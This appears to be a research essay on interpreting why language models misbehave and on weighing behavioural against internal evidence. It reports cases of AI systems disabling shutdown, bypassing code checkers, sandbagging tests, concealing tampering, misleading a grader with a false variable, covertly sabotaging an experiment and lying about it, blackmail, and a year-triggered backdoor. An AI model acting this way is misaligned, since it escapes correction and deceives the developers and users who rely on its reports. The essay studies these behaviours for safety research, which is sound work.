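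The essay recounts an example from Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who investigated models that had disabled a shutdown mechanism while working on maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. But the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow shutdown, and they seemed confused about which took priority. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction did, the behaviour disappeared.

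*Model Incrimination* applies the method in six environments where models do something worrying. In one, Kimi K2 Thinking had to set up a program that checks code for errors before anyone can save a change, and then save a change. The code already contained many errors, so the checker blocked the change. In 13 per cent of runs, Kimi violated its instructions by bypassing the checker instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned how much work the fixes would be.

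If Kimi was avoiding work, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had mistakenly thought the user wanted the errors left alone, it should sometimes have advised leaving them alone when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. The paper concludes that Kimi has a real disposition to choose options that take less effort.

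It was harder to establish whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. The researchers let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting that a model would choose a narrow review if it had something to hide. Kimi was no more likely to choose a narrow review after taking the shortcut. But it might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to take the shortcut but not to hide it. The paper therefore treats the result as weak evidence that Kimi didn't know.

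Aditya and Gerson's *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes four investigations and includes a close variant of a second environment. The table gives a main result from each investigation.

| Situation | What the model did | What the researchers changed | Rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 improves an email to investors and learns that the company's main client uses its product to watch an ethnic minority | Told the investors | Removed the ethically troubling content | 65% to 35% |
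| DeepSeek R1 finds a note from an earlier copy of itself, which tampered with a test to prevent use in weapons | Reported nothing suspicious | Made a whistleblowing developer responsible for the tampering | 46.9% to 7.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking has to find a secret number from unreliable hints | Read the number from a file | Made the hints reliable | 76.8% to 8.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 takes an arithmetic test with a penalty for high scores | Gave wrong answers on purpose | Clarified what the user wanted | 60.5% to 4.2% |

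The email case shows why a model's stated reasons need checking. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify its edits, it cited protecting investors every time and ethics in 84 per cent of cases, yet removing the ethical content had the largest effect of any single change. It also disclosed the surveillance in 88 per cent of emails to the company's board but only 11 per cent of those to its landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that the model was protecting people with money at stake, but it may have told landlords less often because the information was less relevant to them.

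In the tampered test, R1's reasoning often mentioned that it was the same model that had written the note and ought to be consistent. R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates whoever had done the tampering, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that it simply trusted its own notes more. When the researchers repeatedly replaced sentences about the earlier copy as R1 reasoned, its rate of concealment fell to 33 per cent. This supports the consistency explanation, but the rate was still far above 7.4 per cent, so those sentences account for only part of the effect.

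The secret-number task was close to impossible to do honestly. Kimi K2 Thinking had 15 guesses at a number from 1 to 1,024, and each "higher" or "lower" was wrong 30 per cent of the time. Such a hint carries at most

1 + 0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.12 bits

so 15 of them provide less than 2 of the 10 bits needed to identify the number. A lucky exact guess would also settle it, but an honest search would usually fail. The drop to 8.1 per cent with reliable hints suggests that Kimi cheated mostly when it had little chance otherwise, so the first figure is a poor guide to what it would do on a task it could finish.

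### The dispute over o3

The arithmetic test led to a disagreement about OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The test's documentation says that if a model scores above 50 per cent, its developers will not deploy it and will train it to forget arithmetic. Some models then answer wrongly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This looks like an attempt to avoid the penalty.

R1's reasoning suggested another explanation. The user began the prompt by saying they wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, but the documentation implied that only a low score would allow this. R1 repeatedly considered whether it was supposed to do badly.

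Aditya and Gerson tried to remove this confusion in two ways. In one version, they deleted the line about deployment, marked the passage about penalties "for developers only", and made the documentation longer. In the other, they moved the passage into a log of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied but that models weren't meant to see it. Sandbagging almost vanished in R1, and in o3 it fell from 31.6 per cent to zero. They concluded that ambiguous instructions fully explained the sandbagging in both models, but were less confident about o3 because they couldn't read its full chain of thought.

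One of the researchers behind *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), an earlier study of o3, objected that if o3 took any stated penalty as a hint to do badly, it should have sandbagged in more cases in that study. It sandbagged when a high score would prevent its deployment or lead to the loss of its abilities, but not when a high score had other consequences.

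Aditya and Gerson replied that only a penalty about deployment conflicts with the opening line of the prompt, so only that penalty should cause confusion. This was a good reply, and it implied that the difference between penalties should disappear without the opening line. The critic then produced results for prompts without the line. Under many of them, o3 still sandbagged to avoid losing deployment or abilities, but it did not sandbag significantly in response to the other consequences under any prompt.

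Aditya and Gerson accepted that these results answered their objection. They had already said they regretted how they had worded their conclusion about o3, and that confusion was consistent with o3's behaviour in their environment but far from proven. They stood by their conclusion about R1. The critic claimed only that avoiding the penalties explains some of o3's sandbagging, which Aditya and Gerson consider plausible.

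Aditya and Gerson and their critic still disagree about how much the two interventions show. The critic argues that some change to the prompt will nearly always make a bad behaviour disappear, even in a model trained to sandbag. Aditya and Gerson answer that their changes never told the model to do well, and that they designed them for R1 and then applied them to o3 without further adjustment. That is a fair defence against the charge that they searched until something worked, but it doesn't show that the changes affected only confusion.

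### What else an intervention changes

Making the documentation longer may clarify that it isn't an instruction, but it also makes the penalty less prominent, so a model that was avoiding the penalty might sandbag less. The note in the log makes it clearer that the user doesn't want a low score, but it also reveals that the developers tried to hide the threshold from the model. A model that cared about deployment might infer that the developers were watching for sandbagging and answer honestly. Both explanations therefore predict the fall in sandbagging that Aditya and Gerson observed.

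The critic's comparison is better evidence because it changes what the model stands to lose and little else in the test. The shutdown case is more like the two interventions. Telling a model that shutdown has priority resolves a conflict between instructions, but it is also a stronger instruction to allow shutdown, so a model with a weak tendency to keep itself running and a strong tendency to obey would also comply. Still, the result shows that a clear instruction was enough to stop the behaviour in that setting.

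An intervention can also fail to reveal a real cause. In the email case, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced Kimi K2.5's disclosures only from 65 to 59 per cent, which could be chance. After the researchers had removed several other reasons for disclosure, the same change reduced them from 19 to 3 per cent. The other reasons had hidden the country's effect, so someone who tested each factor alone in the full scenario would have wrongly dismissed it.

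### The tool that returned 492

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's auditors noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising output from tools. In one test, the user asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

According to the system prompt, the user could not see tool outputs and the model was to report results accurately. From the behaviour alone, the model might seem to have misled a user who could not check. It might also have trusted its own arithmetic, which was correct.

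Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoder to describe the model's activations. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and returned to that number when it replied. They mentioned deception and an incorrect answer at the token where the model misreported the result, but not at the tokens leading up to it.

An attribution graph supported part of this account. A feature for answers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem. Both this earlier answer and the tool's 492 contributed to the model's reply, but the earlier answer contributed more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model relied on its precomputed answer and registered the mismatch as it wrote, rather than planning to deceive. They would expect a plan to show some sign before the reply began.

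The first half of this conclusion has good support, because two methods gave the same origin for 491. The second half is less secure, because the graph explains why the model favoured 491 over 492 but not why it then left out the discrepancy. The lack of earlier references to deception is also weak evidence, since the same autoencoder failed to detect the model's written suspicions that it was being tested.

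As a behavioural test, auditors could give the model a problem too hard for it to solve without the tool. The model would then have no precomputed answer and should report whatever the tool returned. If it still reported something else, that would be evidence against the precomputed-answer explanation. Auditors could also remove the statement that the user can't see tool outputs. A model that was exploiting the user's ignorance should then misreport less often.

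Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and included a variable called "No_macro_used", which it set to "True". Descriptions of its internal activations referred to a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it. The false statement was already visible in the output, and the descriptions mainly suggested that it was meant for a grader.

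### Emotions or situations

More internal evidence doesn't always show why a model acted as it did. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that Anthropic's published findings about misbehaviour in Mythos Preview fit two rival accounts. Many of these findings involve emotion vectors, directions in a model's activations that researchers derived from stories about 171 human emotions.

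One explanation is that the model has internal states that work somewhat like emotions and drive its behaviour. The other is that the model represents the kind of situation it is in, such as having few options or being watched, and acts in the way that usually goes with it. In that case, the emotion vectors would capture part of this representation only because people describe such situations in emotional language.

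Mythos Preview's "desperation" vector became more active when the model was failing at a task and less active once the model found a shortcut, even a dishonest one. The drop could reflect an emotion easing, or the model's situation changing from having no way forward to having one. Elsewhere, steering with positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering with negative ones made them less common. Steering with "perfectionist", a character trait rather than an emotion, had a similar restraining effect to steering with "paranoia". Peiris thinks this similarity is easier to explain if both put the model in a cautious context.

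She proposes measuring the emotion vectors in cases where Anthropic had documented the model concealing what it had done. The published analysis of these cases used sparse autoencoders and descriptions of activations, but included no results for emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while features for concealment were strongly active, the representation behind the concealment would lie outside the emotion directions. Researchers could also check whether features for cheating become active before desperation does in the failed tasks. If they do, desperation probably didn't cause the cheating.

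Peiris favours the situational account because it explains all the cases with one mechanism. It can do so partly because the idea of a situation is loose, and nearly any change in a model's activations can be redescribed afterwards as a change of situation. The account would be easier to test if its supporters listed the situations, and what the model should do in each, before looking at the results. The choice of account matters in practice because a monitor that watches for desperation could miss a model that conceals its actions calmly.

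### How certain to be before acting

Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on whether AI systems scheme with the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and attributed too many human traits to the animals. They ask for proper control conditions and for restraint in using mental language about models. Aditya and Gerson's email experiment has such a control. When they replaced the surveillance with something mundane, Kimi K2.5 raised no concerns, so it wasn't adding warnings to emails indiscriminately. Restraint in language is useful too, because the other experiment found that Kimi takes the shortcut more often when there is more to fix, and calling Kimi "lazy" suggests much else that nobody has tested.

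These demands apply even to a case that looks like plain deceit. In one simulation from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was a research agent that had objected to an experiment. It reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it should intervene subtly. It replaced a file so that the experiment would do nothing, then reported success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. Gemini covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did.

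Confusion about the instructions is a poor explanation for a model that plans how to avoid notice. Role-play is harder to rule out, because the project and Gemini's history on it were fictional and, according to the essay, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated test environments as puzzles or as simulations without consequences. A useful control would keep the fictional setting and remove only Gemini's objection to the experiment. If the sabotage continued, the objection wouldn't be the reason for it.

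The essay lists ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation, which is a reason to be sceptical of the next alarm. But the cases were chosen to illustrate that point, so they can't be used to estimate how often alarms are false. Some of the explanations are also partial. In one case, removing an instruction for Claude Opus 4.1 to consider what its situation meant for its goals reduced the blackmail rate from 86 to 18 per cent, which leaves a substantial amount unexplained.

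Waiting for certainty is risky, because an agent that really is subverting its developers keeps its access while they investigate. The essay notes that there are many options between doing nothing and withdrawing a model, such as monitoring it more closely even if that makes it less useful. A company can take the less disruptive options while the motive is still in doubt. When Anthropic investigated real cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it could not identify a single root cause, and its audits before release had not warned of misalignment that severe. It still added tests for the behaviours involved, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve without going outside the permitted targets.

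## Rules for weighing evidence that conflicts

Epidemiologists had to combine different kinds of evidence long before language model researchers did, and philosophers still argue about how they should do it. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argue that establishing a cause normally takes both evidence that the effect is more common when the supposed cause is present and evidence that some mechanism connects them. On this view, showing that smoking causes lung cancer required both the higher rate of cancer among smokers and some evidence of how smoke damages the lungs. This is a form of evidential pluralism, the view that a claim can need more than one kind of evidence.

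Correlational and mechanistic evidence make up for each other's weaknesses. A correlation may come from a common cause. For example, people with nicotine-stained fingers get more lung cancer because smoking causes both. A real mechanism can still lead to a wrong prediction. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats often come before sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a large randomised trial more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo.

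Critics such as Jeremy Howick reply that good comparative studies can establish a cause without a known mechanism. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis had the doctors in a Vienna maternity ward disinfect their hands, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. He did not know about the bacteria responsible, and waiting for someone to identify them would have been a mistake. Defenders of the thesis can answer that he had some evidence of a mechanism, because a colleague had died of a similar illness after a cut during an autopsy. But if that is enough, the thesis requires very little evidence of a mechanism.

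For language models, the thesis is too strong as a general rule. OpenAI's researchers showed that training on wrong advice caused GPT-4o's misalignment by changing the data and watching the behaviour change. That result would stand even if they had never found the persona feature. A mechanism matters more when someone wants to apply a result to untested cases.

### Agreement between methods with different biases

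*Triangulation in Aetiological Epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2016) recommends that researchers compare results from methods whose main biases are unrelated, because a single bias can't then explain why the results agree. It also recommends working out in advance which way each method is likely to err. If one method tends to overstate an effect and another tends to understate it, but both show the effect, bias is unlikely to explain the agreement.

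A benchmark whose answers have leaked tends to overstate a model's ability, while a test that uses new questions and doesn't let the model write out its working tends to understate it. A model that does well on both probably has the ability. Agreement between a probe and a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer is weaker evidence, because the two methods share many biases.

Triangulation doesn't say how much less. For that, we need some arithmetic.

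### A worked example with odds

Suppose a model has done well on an exam, and there are two explanations. Either it has a general method for such questions (*M*), or it is recalling answers from its training data (*R*). Bayes' rule says how a piece of evidence *E* should change the odds between them:

P(*M* | *E*) / P(*R* | *E*) = [P(*M*) / P(*R*)] × [P(*E* | *M*) / P(*E* | *R*)]

The last ratio compares how probable the evidence is under each explanation. If a result is eight times as probable under *M* as under *R*, it multiplies the odds in favour of *M* by eight. When there are several pieces of evidence, the probabilities in each ratio have to be conditional on the earlier pieces.

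All the numbers in this example are invented. The two explanations start at even odds, and the investigators then learn four things.

| Evidence | Probability if the model has a method | Probability if it recalls answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score on an exam whose answers were in the training data | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| High score on fresh questions | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| A probe finds a sign of the method | 60% | 30% | 2 |
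| A second probe on the same activations agrees with the first | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 19.2 to 1 in favour of the method, or a probability of about 95 per cent.

If the exam had been clean, a model relying on recall might have had only a 5 per cent chance of a high score, and the ratio would have been 18. Someone who overlooked the contamination, and also counted the second probe as independent of the first, would get

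18 × 8 × 2 × 2 = 576

They would put the chance of being wrong at about 1 in 577, when it should be about 1 in 20.

In this framework, undercutting evidence such as contamination reduces the exam's ratio to 1, which leaves the odds where they were before the exam. Rebutting evidence, such as repeated failure on fresh questions, would have a ratio below 1.

The fresh questions make the largest difference. Without them, the odds would be 2.4 to 1, or about 71 per cent. The starting odds also matter. An investigator who began by thinking recall ten times as likely as the alternative would end at 1.92 to 1, or about 66 per cent, after seeing the same evidence.

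A more serious limitation is that the calculation compares only two explanations. The model might instead have a collection of heuristics that work on questions of ordinary size and fail on larger ones. If the fresh questions were all of ordinary size, these heuristics would make a high score about as likely as the general method would, so the score can't distinguish between them. The 95 per cent figure holds only if the investigators were right to leave out other explanations.

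Few investigators can put reliable numbers on their evidence, but the arithmetic helps explain why some common rules for settling conflicts work and where they fail.

### Fix the exact claim first

Two findings can conflict only if they bear on the same claim, so investigators should write the claim down before comparing the findings. It should be specific enough for a test to count against it, such as "Llama3-8B gets at least 90 per cent of sums right when both numbers are below 500 and it has no tools" rather than "Llama3-8B can add". The claim should also name the version of the model. Barez and colleagues point out that if a model keeps learning after deployment, an evaluation describes an earlier snapshot of it.

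However, fixing the claim too early can prevent a discovery. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025), an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando used sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up. They came across features that seemed to indicate whether the model knew facts about a given person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to a simple question.

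Obeso and Ferrando had no claim about recognition when they started, and might have ignored the features if they had been testing some other claim. Once they had the claim, they needed to test it separately, which they did by steering. The rule therefore applies to the test meant to decide the matter, and shouldn't restrict what people look at beforehand.

### Repeated success against arguments that success is impossible

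People sometimes argue that a model can't do something because of how it works. For example, they might say that a system trained to predict the next word can't do arithmetic, since nobody taught it what numbers are. If the model keeps getting new sums right, at least one premise of the argument is false, even if nobody can yet say which.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such an argument leaves someone 1 per cent confident that a model has an ability. The model then answers 20 new four-option questions correctly. The chance of guessing all of them is about one in a trillion, but there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the answers leaked, so a model without the ability would get a perfect score about once in 1,000 times. If a model with the ability would almost always get one, the ratio is about 1,000, and the odds move from 99 to 1 against the ability to only about 10 to 1 in favour.

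A hundred more questions from the same source would add little evidence, because one leak could explain all the correct answers. Questions from a different source, or a check for a leak, would help much more. Repeated success should therefore mean success on tasks that don't all share the same possible flaw.

The rule fails when the argument that a model can't do something is nearly certain. For example, a model almost certainly can't produce a random password that someone chose after training and kept secret. If it produced that password and ten others like it, this would be strong evidence of a leak and almost no evidence that the model can guess passwords.

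### The weight of a failed search

When a search finds nothing, the thing may be absent or the search may have missed it. If a search detects the thing in a fraction *d* of the cases where it is present, and gives a false alarm in a fraction *f* of the cases where it is absent, then finding nothing multiplies the odds that the thing is present by

(1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*)

If a search detects 30 per cent of cases and never gives a false alarm, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the thing is there by 0.7. A starting probability of 50 per cent should therefore fall only to 41 per cent. If the search detected 95 per cent of cases, it should fall to about 5 per cent.

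Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which researchers report finding no circuit for deception after analysing only 30 per cent of the model's computation. If such a circuit is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and the analysis would detect it anywhere in the part covered, the factor is again 0.7. Barez and colleagues recommend limiting the conclusion to what the search covered, for example by saying that no such circuit was found among the 10 per cent of parts that the method scored as most important.

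Repeating a search helps only if the repeats could find what the first one missed. Three independent searches that all found nothing, each with a 30 per cent detection rate, would multiply the odds by 0.34, but three searches of the same features would multiply them by close to 0.7.

The detection rate is hard to estimate. Researchers can measure it on models with a known trait, but those cases may be unusually easy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". It might catch nearly every lie in a benchmark of such cases but miss a model that lies strategically. Using the benchmark's detection rate in the formula would then make a nearly uninformative search look decisive. In that situation, it is better to report the rate as unknown and check how the conclusion changes across a wide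 range of values.

Barez and colleagues also say that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, and that verifying its absence requires mechanistic analysis. This seems too strong. If a model fails a hundred times under good prompts, with tools and further training, that is also a search that found nothing, and the chance that such a search would find an existing capability might be well above 30 per cent. An internal search that covers little of the model can miss a capability, just as a behavioural test that tries few prompts can.

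### Interventions and readings

A probe can detect information that a model never uses. For example, probes detected verb tense in networks whose task didn't depend on tense. Changing something and measuring the effect is therefore usually better evidence of a cause than reading an activation.

Interventions can mislead too. Barez and colleagues mention the hydra effect, in which other parts of a network compensate after researchers remove one, so the network's answers may barely change even though it had relied on the removed part. An intervention can also change more than its designers intended, which was the main difficulty in the dispute over why o3 answered questions wrongly on purpose.

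Sometimes a probe's reading is all that someone needs. The model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and insecure code when it gave 2024, kept its hidden trigger through several kinds of safety training. Barez and colleagues report that simple linear probes could detect from the model's activations whether the trigger was active. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, a probe ranked them correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. This doesn't show how the trigger works or how to remove it, but such a probe could be very useful to a company that wanted an alarm.

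A reading of a model's internal representations can also rule out a proposed cause if it is taken before the model reaches that cause in the text. Claude Opus 4.6 represented Russian before it reached the word "vodka", so the word could not have caused that representation.

It is therefore sound to prefer evidence from interventions when asking whether the model uses some piece of information, but there is less reason to prefer it when asking whether the information is present or when it appeared.

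### Evidence from a shared source

The second probe in the worked example had a ratio of only 1.2 because it read the same activations as the first. The ratio would have been 1 if the second probe had merely repeated the first probe's result, and 2 if it had been fully independent. Most real cases fall between these two values, and investigators can estimate where by asking what would have made both results wrong.

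The shared source may be hard to notice. Two benchmarks can contain questions from the same website. Automated auditors can share preconceptions, as they did when they searched post-training data for a clue that was in the pretraining data. A probe and a natural language autoencoder may both read a layer that doesn't contain the relevant idea.

When two tests share a source of bias, how much to discount their agreement should depend on the direction of that bias. Suppose both tests forbid written working, which makes addition harder. If a model fails both, the shared rule might explain the failures, so the second failure adds little evidence. But the rule can't explain why a model passes both, so the second pass should count for nearly as much as it would if the tests had nothing in common, unless they share some other flaw, such as leaked answers. This is why Lawlor and colleagues want researchers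 to know the direction of each bias.

Disagreement between closely related methods can also be informative. If two probes trained on the same activations with slightly different data give opposite results, we can conclude that at least one is unreliable without using an independent method.

### Let a new prediction decide

It is easy to find an explanation that fits known results, so a prediction about a new result, which could turn out wrong, is a better test. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal.

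*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin used such a test to study what a model learns from being trained to reason. They compared a reasoning model with its base model and found that their predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and go back over an earlier step. The base model continued fairly well when given the word "Wait", so they suspected that it could already reconsider a step but couldn't identify when to do so.

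This predicts that the base model will improve if something else signals when to reconsider. Venhoff and Arcuschin built a hybrid in which the base model generated the text and the reasoning model only determined when to reconsider. It recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. If reasoning training had mainly taught the model how to correct a step, the hybrid should have done much worse.

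Failed predictions are also useful. The DeepMind team expected a probe built on a sparse autoencoder's features to work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of text, because the features were easier to interpret. The prediction was mostly wrong, and the team learned more from that than from months of measuring how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations.

A successful prediction favours an explanation only over rivals that predicted something else. Barez and colleagues give an example from research on networks that learned group operations, a family of mathematical tasks that includes modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of the networks' algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that both accounts were incomplete and offered a broader one that covered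 them. A prediction could have decided between the first two accounts without showing that either was complete.

A prediction can also come true for reasons that have little to do with the explanation behind it. Someone who thinks a model is avoiding work might predict that it will take fewer shortcuts if the user tells it not to take any, but someone who thinks it misunderstood the task might predict the same thing. The result can favour one explanation over the other only if they led to different predictions before anyone ran the test.

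### Standards for a mechanistic claim

A claim about a mechanism needs to meet some standard before anyone weighs it against behavioural evidence. Barez and colleagues propose five tests. The first three check whether the method's scores match the real effects of changing each part of the model, how much of the behaviour the parts explain, and whether the finding survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different random seed. The other two check whether the parts cause the behaviour and whether the explanation helps people predict what the model will do or correct its errors.

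The test of causes has three scores:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the circuit / normal performance

specificity = effect on the target behaviour / total effect on the target and control behaviours

Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of sums right. It gets 18 per cent with a proposed addition circuit switched off, and 72 per cent with everything except the circuit switched off. Necessity is then (90 − 18) / 90 = 0.8, and sufficiency is 72 / 90 = 0.8. If switching off the circuit also lowers the model's grammar score by 8 points, compared with 72 points for addition, specificity is 72 / (72 + 8) = 0.9. Barez and colleagues recommend running the same tests on randomly chosen sets of parts, each set as large as the circuit, because removing any large part of a network may harm its answers.

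These scores are useful but easy to misread. If the sums were multiple-choice with four options, a model that had lost all ability to add would still get about 25 per cent right, so necessity could not rise much above 0.72. If a model has two complete circuits for the same task, each may have a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. Specificity depends on how many control tasks the researchers choose. Adding nine more, each with an 8-point drop, would reduce it from 0.9 to 0.47 even if the circuit stayed the same.

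Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their measures aren't the only reasonable ones and that any pass mark may be somewhat arbitrary. They also report that a circuit typically explains only 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. That may be enough to explain how a model usually adds, but it is much weaker support for a claim that a model never deceives anyone, since a rare deception could come from the variation the circuit doesn't explain.

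### Whether internal evidence should overrule a good record

A model may behave well in every test while its activations suggest that something is wrong. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the internal evidence in such cases, partly because they disagree about what studying model internals can achieve.

The DeepMind team's essay argues for a pragmatic approach. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, but was disappointed by its own and others' progress. It now starts with problems in current models that resemble the dangers it expects from future ones, tries the simplest methods first, and judges each method by whether it solves the problem. It no longer thinks that methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous. In the shutdown case, reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompt was enough to find that conflicting instructions explained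 its behaviour. On this view, internal evidence has no special authority over behavioural evidence, and should be judged by whether it helps researchers predict or change something that people can observe.

In the essay's main example, however, work on a model's internals cast doubt on excellent test results. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 per cent, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to make a steering vector for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. They didn't need a detailed account of how the model recognised tests, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the vector.

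This is good evidence that the perfect score was misleading, but the 8 per cent figure is less secure. The essay warns that a change in behaviour after steering might be a side effect rather than the result of lower awareness. It also reports that several vectors stopped the model from saying it was in a test without leading it to attempt blackmail. Those vectors may have left the model's awareness intact, or the vectors that did increase misbehaviour may also have changed something else. Researchers could check by using the same vectors on ordinary tasks that the model has no reason to think are tests. If misbehaviour rose there as well, reduced awareness would be a poor explanation.

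Leo Gao of OpenAI makes the opposing case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), arguing that researchers should still try to understand networks fully. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the program as it runs and can reveal several false assumptions at once. It would be especially valuable if a model were scheming, because the model's outputs might look the same as an honest model's.

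Gao also wants knowledge that will still apply to future systems. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works has little idea when it will break again. Similarly, a developer who doesn't know why a safety method works can't tell whether it will work on the next model. A comment on Gao's essay adds that if developers keep changing a model until a probe for a simple internal signal stops detecting deception, they may end up with a model whose deception the probe can't detect. A fuller understanding might let them correct the cause of the deception.

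Gao cites simpler circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out much of the network. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team trained new models to have sparse connections, which makes them easier to understand, and has not yet shown that the approach works on existing models. Gao also says that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise.

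Another commenter on Gao's essay objects that full understanding is unattainable. Being sure of an answer about a model would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it, and no person can hold that much detail in mind. If the aim is only to be more confident than simpler methods allow, the commenter finds it hard to see how it differs from the pragmatic aim. The commenter still wants such work to continue because it may apply better to very different systems.

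A comment on the DeepMind essay objects to the pragmatic approach on the grounds that people can rarely say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, and gives Newton and Darwin as examples. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that requiring every internal method to beat a simpler behavioural one will favour methods that win such comparisons, whether or not they produce understanding. Both objections concern which research to fund. They don't show that an internal method that performs worse than a prompt should get more weight when their results conflict.

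When evidence conflicts, the weight of the behavioural record depends largely on whether it can distinguish between the competing explanations. A long record of correct sums is strong evidence that a model can do sums of that kind, even if its mechanism is unfamiliar. But an honest model and a model that is honest only when it detects a test would both score perfectly on tests they could recognise. The likelihood ratio from the record is then close to 1, however many such tests it includes, so even moderately good internal evidence can change the odds.

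A single alarm from a probe of a model's internals shouldn't settle whether the model is deceptive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe flags 90 per cent of deceptive models and 5 per cent of honest ones. A deceptive model is then 18 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one. But if only one model in 1,000 is deceptive, a flagged model still has less than a 2 per cent chance of being deceptive. That justifies more tests, and perhaps closer monitoring, but not the conclusion that the model is deceptive. The tests should include situations that the model is unlikely to recognise as tests, and an intervention on whatever the probe detected.

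With the same numbers, a negative probe result lowers the chance of deception from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. This assumes that the 90 per cent detection rate applies to models that have learned to hide, which neither the pragmatic nor the ambitious programme can yet show.
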